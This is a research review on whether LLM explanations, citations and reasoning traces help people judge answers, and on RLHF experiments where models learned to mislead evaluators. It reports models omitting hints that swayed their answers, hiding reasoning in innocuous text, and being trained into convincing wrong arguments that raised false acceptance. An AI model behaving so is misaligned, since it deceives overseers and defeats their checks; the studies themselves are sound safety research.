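Length is a convenient feature to test because a researcher can change it without changing the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

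In one experiment, people saw the three models' default explanations. The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a person would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50. People scored about 0.59 or 0.60 with each model, which corresponds to a d' of roughly 0.3.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which developers can read but users normally don't see. These probabilities were more informative than what the models conveyed to users. Used in the same way, the probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, or a d' of about 1. People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions.

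In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than the phrase alone. The evidence for both effects is strong. The data are 25 times as probable if length matters as if it doesn't in the first comparison, and more than 100 times as probable in the second.

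The extra words changed people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. The model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the added text played no part in that choice.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result for the presence of an explanation. In a preregistered experiment, 308 Americans answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from an imaginary model called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. ChatGPT had written the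 explanations in 2024, for both right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d') | Acceptance threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

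As before, d' and c are calculated from the published acceptance rates. Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

Explanations alone lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer (P about 0.002) but did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones (P about 0.3). People also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average, and explanations of wrong answers scored 5.51.

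The same kind of one-sided explanation seemed to help a little more on the engineering exam. The difference may be chance, but it could also be that explanations on that exam were easier to check. A person with some school maths can follow a derivation and may spot a bad step, but has to already know the population of Brazil or look it up.

### Citations and sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding only links to sources led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Discrimination rose from −0.33 to 0.15 (P about 0.002), while the threshold hardly changed. People also spent about half a minute longer on wrong answers with links than on wrong answers without them, and 45 participants mentioned overruling Theta when a source contradicted it.

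This benefit depended on the quality of the links. All of them led to real pages about the question, and the pages tended to be accurate, so a reader who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. Most people never did, since 189 of the 308 participants didn't click on a single link. When people did click, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time despite a wrong answer from Theta, compared with 24.2% when they had links and ignored them. Even people who opened a source therefore usually ended up agreeing with the wrong answer. (People chose for themselves whether to click, so careful people may account for some of this difference.)

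If people rarely open links, an irrelevant citation might earn as much trust as a relevant one. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some people got relevant links, while others got links taken from earlier participants' questions, which had nothing to do with the answer. Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

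Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increased trust even when they were irrelevant, but their figures only weakly support this. In their regression, a relevant citation added 0.39 points and irrelevance subtracted 0.27, so an irrelevant citation added about 0.13 points. Given the spread of the ratings, an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the effects look more certain than they are.

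*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence from a preregistered experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations significantly raised trust in AI search answers, even when those references were incorrect or made up by the AI.

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment could hover over a citation to see where it led, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked an irrelevant citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted an answer without citations, so checking removed the unearned trust. But their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall. They seem to have treated an irrelevant citation as a fault in one answer, although it was also evidence about the system's reliability.

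The experiments on bad citations measured trust but not whether people caught errors. Kim and colleagues did measure that, but used only good sources. None of these studies tested both good and bad sources on both right and wrong answers. Until one does, the most likely conclusion is that seeing a citation makes people more willing to accept an answer, and that reading its content helps them catch errors.

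A system can also report on its sources directly, so people don't have to read them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches for documents and writes its answer from them. In 300 comparisons, people saw two answers to the same question, one objectively better, and indicated which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair again with explanations that listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a source, or described how much of the topic the answer covered.

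People favoured the better answer in 84 of the 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Without explanations, they often preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Links for individual statements led people to switch from the worse answer to the better one most often (27 times), followed by lists of supporting passages (23) and notes on coverage (19).

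This is a large improvement, but the explanations made the task much easier. They were always truthful, and the worse answer often came with a notice that it had no traceable origin. The sample was also less varied than its size implies, because six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Łajewska and Balog show that people will use an honest warning about quality even when they would have preferred the other answer on style, but not what would happen if the system put the same reassuring notes on both answers.

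### False and contradictory explanations

An explanation that contradicts itself can also alert people to a wrong answer. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment did this. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but its population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

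The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted seven times out of ten, close to the 73% of wrong answers they accepted with no explanation. The comparison rests on only three questions, which the researchers did not choose at random, so the wrong answers to them may simply have been less believable.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested for the same problem by giving people reasoning with deliberate errors. People detected fewer errors where they agreed with the model more and trusted it more. The paper interprets this as a sign that trust mainly reflects agreement with the model's verdict. It is just as plausible that people kept trusting the model because they hadn't noticed the errors. Missing steps were among the hardest errors to catch, possibly because readers fill them in without noticing.

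People sometimes recognise a bad explanation only when they can compare it with a better one. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with help from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models gave different types of explanation for their suggestions, including false ones that the researchers had told them to give. When people rated each response separately, the type of explanation made no significant difference to trust (P = 0.60), and most people agreed that they trusted the assistant. But when they ranked several responses side by side, they placed the false explanations below the ordinary ones.

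Users normally see one response at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to ordinary use. But these ratings were bunched near the top of the scale, which could easily have hidden a difference, so they don't show that people can't detect a false explanation on its own. Headlines also have no correct answer, so participants had no error to catch. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that even the ordinary explanations may not have described how the models chose their headlines.

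Some responses began with an empty reassurance that the assistant had thought carefully about its answer. Participants ranked these as less trustworthy than responses with an actual explanation, and some named the reassurance as a reason for distrust.

### Warnings and arguments on both sides

If explanations often make people too ready to accept answers, one possible remedy is to make people more suspicious. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested this on 400 people, who solved logic problems from a law school entrance exam and estimated quantities from images. They answered each question alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that left the answer implicit. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, probably because people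 became more sceptical of all advice, including good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

A warning is more useful when it appears mainly on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues had the models express different degrees of certainty and found that people's confidence closely followed the wording, even though it was unrelated to how certain the model was. They then reanalysed only the ratings where the two matched, so that "I am not sure" came with a low internal probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and for all three models people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the default explanations.

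The matched wording still didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could better tell when to doubt the model, but they had no better answer to give. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. In the cases where they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Being better at telling right answers from wrong ones is more useful to an overseer who can reject an answer and ask an expert than to one who has to supply the answer alone.

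Showing people arguments for and against an answer doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities. Debate between models turns a similar idea into a training method. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the arguments against a right answer were sometimes weak. For one correctly solved integral, DeepSeek V3 could only suggest that somebody might have made a sign error or forgotten to halve the result. Such errors are possible in almost any calculation, so a reader has to judge whether any of them happened.

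People who read both sides nevertheless accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group. They were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who read the traces (discrimination of 0.54 against 0.57), and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. Reading the traces seemed to make people readier to accept answers, while reading the two-sided arguments left their threshold unchanged, but this difference could be chance (P about 0.13).

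People shown traces would do better than people shown both sides if the AI were more reliable. If it were right 90% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people with traces would make the correct decision about 72% of the time and people with both sides about 66%. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time. When people are this poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, reviewing a reliable AI's answers is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

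## Tests on models: does the displayed reasoning produce the answer?

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a language model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. They can edit or cut the trace and see whether the answer changes, which is the removal test applied to text. They can plant a hint in the question and, when the model follows it, check whether the trace mentions the hint. Or they can train similar models on correct and corrupted traces and compare their accuracy.

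These tests can disagree, because a trace can help produce an answer without being faithful, and the reverse.

### Early tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reported an influential early test of heat maps for image classifiers, like those that Jabbour and colleagues showed to clinicians. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned settings with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods then produced very different maps, as they should, but others produced nearly the same maps, which still traced the outline of an object that the classifier could no longer recognise. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of these failures came from Adebayo and colleagues' choice of tasks, not from the methods.

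*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two starting points for these tests on language models, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the bias. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and found that how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a lot from task to task. Both studies predate models trained specifically to reason at length, but later studies have repeated both kinds of test on such models.

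### Planted hints

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace only 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

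Young repeated the main test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace disclosed the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% this time, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the automated judge used a broader definition of disclosure, and R1 may have changed. Classifying the same responses another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A single disclosure rate therefore means little without the details of the test, although the traces left out some influences in every version.

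Some of those omissions may not be real, because models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests overlook this variation. The hint with the lowest disclosure rate (35.5%) was a claim that the model had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. The test counted it as changing the answer in 650 of about 6,000 runs. If simply asking again would have changed 10% of answers, about a third of those changes would have landed on the hinted option by chance. The test would have counted each one as the hint's influence, probably undisclosed. Chance would then account for about 200 of the 650 cases. Young chose settings that reduce this variation, but they probably don't eliminate it.

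In a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and in no final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, which seems too strong, because a final answer normally gives only a conclusion and a short justification. Still, an overseer who reads only the final answer would usually not learn that the hint played a part.

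Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests stop being informative once models get good at ignoring hints. The models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs on average, so the objection doesn't apply to them, but it may apply to stronger models.

A more basic limit is that the hint test doesn't measure whether reasoning traces help produce the answers. If a model adopts an answer attributed to a professor and then writes three paragraphs of chemistry to support it, those paragraphs are much like a post-hoc explanation. On the next question, without a hint, the model may use three similar paragraphs to work out its answer.

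### Cutting the trace short

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model favoured each possible answer after every step of its reasoning trace, to find when it settled on one. The model typically moved between guesses, then switched sharply to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ended. The remaining steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping at the switch shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy.

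*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a smaller figure for the idle part, finding that the last 15% to 30% of the trace had a negligible effect on the answer. One model, Google's Gemma, solved logic problems accurately even though its written steps scored as a hindrance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a mathematical solution changed the chance of a right answer. Steps that mattered were substantially more common with a model's extended "thinking" mode off than with it on, when a trace can run to more than a thousand steps.

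An overseer who reads such a trace may well find the last part the most reassuring, because the model seems to be confirming its result. The answer has usually stopped changing by then, but that doesn't show the checks are useless, since a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. To show that they are useless, an experimenter would have to insert an error before the checks and test whether they detect it. Scalena and colleagues' result does suggest that late checks rarely corrected a wrong answer on the tasks tested.

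*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used an automated detector to flag steps that looked like padding, then cut the trace at those points. The cut improved accuracy on tasks with simple answers, but on calculation-heavy tasks it left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, because the model was still working out the answer.

### Why some problems need written steps

The design of most language models gives a theoretical reason to expect this difference. They are Transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new token (a word or part of a word). Later layers can't send results back to earlier ones, except by producing a token that the model then reads as input. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the stack can perform therefore has to pass through the written text.

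Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the longest chain of operations that the model can carry out without writing anything down is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where T is the number of tokens of text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the chain. Writing one more token, by contrast, allows the model to begin another chain that builds on the last.

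*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) turns the removal test into a theorem. It defines the "load-bearing gap" as

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the model's own trace} - \text{accuracy with a replacement trace}.$$

If the replacement does not depend on what the original trace contained, the model's accuracy on tasks that are as sequential as possible falls to what it could have reached without reasoning, however its developers trained it.

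This is the strongest argument against treating all visible reasoning as a show for the reader, because on some tasks the trace must help produce the answer. The theory doesn't identify which everyday questions require this, though recalling a fact presumably doesn't. Newer models also solve more problems without visible reasoning than older ones did. However, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a proxy for how much consecutive reasoning open-weight models can do without writing it down has grown only slowly.

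The theory also doesn't guarantee that a person can follow the calculation. The text has to contain the information, but its ordinary meaning may not convey it. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that appears to be about something else.

### Mazes with the wrong reasoning attached

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested directly whether the meaning of a trace matters. They trained small Transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search program, which logged every square it considered. Natural-language reasoning is hard to mark as right or wrong, but a program can check every entry in these logs.

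After training on 500,000 mazes, a model that had seen only solutions found a valid path through 10.0% of new mazes. A model that had also seen search logs solved 79.9%. A third model was trained on shuffled logs, which paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. It solved 83.3%, although none of its correct paths came after a valid log.

With cave-like mazes, the advantage of shuffled logs was much larger, at 89.1% against 56.2%. When the researchers shuffled only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the shuffled share grew. They conclude that a trace helps because its form is consistent, not because it is correct.

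Further training that rewarded valid paths made correct answers a less reliable sign of valid reasoning. The accuracy of the cave-maze model trained on correct logs rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

In these experiments, the trace as a whole was very useful, but its apparent meaning contributed almost nothing. A reader who took one of the shuffled model's logs for a record of its search would be wrong about how the model found the path.

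Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that correct answers and valid logs are only loosely connected in models trained on correct logs. The evidence for this is weaker. For the model that scored 79.9%, 97.7% of correct paths came with a fully valid log, and a single illegal entry was enough to spoil a log. That looks like a close connection, at least on familiar mazes. (On mazes harder than any in training, in a related experiment, the figure dropped to 51.8%.)

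These models had about 380 million parameters and had never learned a human language. A large language model is trained on billions of sentences that use words with their usual meanings, so it may be more likely to use them that way. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after training Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, on the same kinds of data.

### Traces that train well and traces that read well

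In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025, revised 2026), their colleagues Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati asked a similar question about ordinary language and added human raters. Developers often improve small models by training them on a larger model's traces, which is called distillation. It is convenient to assume that the best traces for distillation are also correct and easy to follow.

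The experiments used questions about short passages. One passage listed a man's jobs with their dates, and the question was where else he had worked while employed at a particular university. For each question, a program wrote a trace with two steps, first classifying the question and then quoting the relevant fact. Incorrect traces had the wrong category and the wrong fact, but every training example still ended with the right answer.

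| Model and type of question | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping events | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, overlapping events | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlapping events | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web searches | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, simple stories | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
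| Llama-3.2-1B, simple stories | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces gave better results than training on incorrect ones in four rows and worse results in three, once by only three questions out of 376. With correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B scored 11 points lower on overlapping events and 6 points higher on web searches, and both differences are hard to explain by the choice of test questions. So correct traces are not reliably better training data, but these results don't show that correctness is irrelevant. The largest model did slightly better with correct traces, though that difference could be chance.

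In five of the seven rows, models trained without any traces beat models trained on correct traces. Most of these questions require finding a few facts in a passage, and the models apparently didn't need traces to do that. If so, these questions are a poor test of whether displayed reasoning helps produce the answer.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether right answers were statistically independent of right traces. For two models trained on incorrect traces, the test statistics were 0.34 and 2.93, below the 3.84 needed to reject independence, and they conclude that "the null hypothesis is correct". That is a mistake, because failing to find a connection doesn't prove there is none, and the larger statistic corresponds to a P value of about 0.09. The test also left out the models trained on correct traces, which were more likely to use them.

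The comparison with human raters used four kinds of trace for the overlapping-events questions: R1's own traces, summaries of them, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from them, and the program's correct two-step traces. Training on R1's traces gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B. Training on the program's traces gave the worst accuracy.

A hundred people then rated the traces on scales from 1 to 5. Twenty-five people rated each kind of trace, and each person judged five examples. The figures below are averages of the ratings within each group of questions.

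| Kind of trace | Interpretability | Mental workload |
|---|---|---|
| R1's own traces | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Summaries of R1's traces | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Program's correct traces | 4.8 | 2.5 |

People rated R1's traces the least interpretable, at 3.39, and by far the most tiring to read. An earlier paper on the ratings, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports P values of about 0.0002 for the differences in interpretability between R1's traces and the program's. People therefore preferred the traces that were least effective for training the models.

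This is a real mismatch, but it falls short of a dissociation between trust and competence, because nobody rated trust or decided whether to accept an answer. Interpretability may be a poor substitute. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people found R1's traces the least helpful of the texts they saw, yet they accepted more right answers with them than without. (The raters did score "faithfulness", but the questions were about gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the passage. They had no way of seeing what had produced the answer.)

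The training comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. R1's traces are far longer than the program's, which averaged about 45 words, so the two differ in much more than readability. R1's traces also came only from questions R1 had answered correctly. All four models are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

A trace's value as training data is different from its role when the trained model answers a question. R1's traces might teach a small model useful methods that it could later apply without writing them out, or the model might need to write a long trace every time. Bhambri and colleagues' accuracy figures fit both possibilities. To find out which is right, someone would have to edit or remove the trained models' traces, as Lanham and colleagues did with Claude.

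### Using explanations to predict a model

An explanation might still be useful to an overseer if it indicates what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

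$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. The result also held for reasoning traces. This is evidence that such text is more than decoration, and the result did not depend on any model being misled by a hint.

To test how much of the gain comes from a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and other families lost even less. Another model's explanation therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder is good evidence that models have some private knowledge of their own decisions, but any capable model would have guessed most of what the explanations conveyed.

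Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read one got the next case wrong. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for five predictors given explanations from two Qwen models, one of them very large. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed. Mayne and colleagues used data on patients and employees from tidy tables with a handful of features.

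All these predictors were models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which may be chance. Considering each question a second time could explain some of the extra confidence, and GPT-4 is an old model. This is still the closest these studies come to showing that explanations raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth's summary, that explanations consistently improve predictions, understates that gap.

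### Reading traces as explanations

Researchers disagree about what overseers should conclude from these results. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop treating traces as reasoning at all, largely because of the maze experiments. Those experiments show that a trace can look like a method without being one, but they don't show that this is usually the case in large models. The theoretical results also imply that on sufficiently sequential problems, replacing the trace would ruin the answer.

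Young describes a more practical position, from Baker and colleagues, that a trace can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't faithfully describe the model's computation. An overseer looking for cheating only needs a trace that tends to look different when the model cheats. That is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness, which a reader relies on when a tidy derivation persuades them that an answer is right.

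Finding out whether a particular product's displayed reasoning produces its answers requires tests that developers mostly don't publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends using hints to detect justifications made up after the fact, editing the written steps to find out whether they are necessary, and rewording them to detect hidden codes. It found in November 2026 that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of such tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports.

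## Training experiments: does optimising for approval raise persuasiveness alone?

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024) that changing only the explanation, and not the prediction, can change what people believe. Experimenters test whether training exploits this by rewarding a model for some form of approval, then comparing its accuracy and people's verdicts before and after.

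### Reading questions and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It distinguishes three rewards. The first is true correctness, which developers want but which is usually too expensive to measure. The second is a rating from one person with limited time. The third is a stand-in for that rating, such as a reward model's score, and this is what training maximises. A system can exploit the stand-in without fooling people, because its output may look obviously bad to them. Wen and colleagues therefore trained on the stand-in and measured the other two.

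In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. They trained a general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, and a task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests. It correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as those verdicts correlated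 with each other (0.63).

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Set-up | Change in approval | False acceptance rate | Wrong verdicts |
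|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False acceptance rose by as much as 24.1 points on reading questions and by 18.3 points on programs, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment as an example, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model.

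These figures also show which outputs gained the extra approval. A wrong verdict means either accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one, so with every quantity measured as a share of all outputs,

$$\Delta\,\text{wrong outputs accepted} = \frac{\Delta\,\text{approval} + \Delta\,\text{wrong verdicts} - \Delta\,\text{correctness}}{2}.$$

With the general reward model, 9.3 of the 9.4 points of extra approval went to wrong answers. If the programs' correctness stayed level, nearly all of their extra approval also went to wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every hundred and about five fewer right ones, which left their verdicts less accurate than a coin toss.

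This is a worse outcome than the theory predicted, because evaluators' discrimination fell instead of staying the same.

The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contained signs of the error, such as a switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable, so training seems to have removed the clues that people had been using. Training also made wrong programs harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, an evaluator caught the error in a program written before training, which passed 58.3% of the official tests. The evaluator of the version written after training accepted it, though it passed only 26.8%.

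Chance is an unlikely explanation. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the model's training, and the P values were 0.003 for both reading set-ups and 0.049 for programming. The evaluators also did not stop trying, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people repeat the evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than under training for approval. On the reading task, this training improved the model's choice of answer but did not reward better arguments, so evaluators were often unsure. This is the opposite dissociation, since the system became more competent without winning much more trust.

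### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this experiment and became an audit of its code. The researchers reproduced the automated part of the reading result, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell. But their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so the researchers looked for the cause.

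The training program had cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two answers and the argument it was scoring, but none of the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to tell whether it was right. In the model S = Q + wP, this corresponds to a very large w.

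They then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, gave it and the reward model the full story, and had it write its justification before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. (Their training curves start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%. Early in training, the model sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer, so some of the rise on those curves comes from learning the format.)

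This is strong evidence that the original reading result doesn't describe well-run training. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups, with limited computing power, and did not repeat the human study. Their result shows that competence can rise when the reward model is given the story, but not that persuasiveness stayed the same. More than a quarter of the answers were still wrong after training, and nobody has checked whether these were more convincing than the wrong answers given before it.

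Chandna and colleagues also made several changes at once. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories evidently produced most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so shortening alone can't explain the original decline. They say that reward hacking had disappeared in this run, meaning that the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. That definition is too narrow for the question here, because if the reward rose and accuracy stayed near chance, the model was still learning to win approval without getting better at the task.

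In the control run, training on true correctness improved accuracy on the reading task, which is puzzling because the run presumably used the same shortened stories. The model may have learned something from the few answerable questions, or from the wording of the options. If so, the reward model's lack of information about the story probably did more damage than the trained model's own.

The programming result has held up better, though mainly because nobody has rerun the experiment. The training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged cramped, unreadable code. But most of the problems were intact, and the reward depended on running the model's code, so it measured whether the code worked, even if the tests didn't cover enough.

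The original authors stand by their claim in a reply to Chandna and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly shortens text, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long documents, even if the leading laboratories have it. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also regard intention as a matter of degree, and describe their system as a "model organism", a simplified case built for studying a problem.

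The point about busy people is partly right, since raters do judge answers about documents they haven't read. But the evaluators in the human study had the story and three minutes to consult it, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The original paper also presents its set-up as standard practice. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but this is easy to miss. Chandna and colleagues found no discussion of the omission or of the shortened stories.

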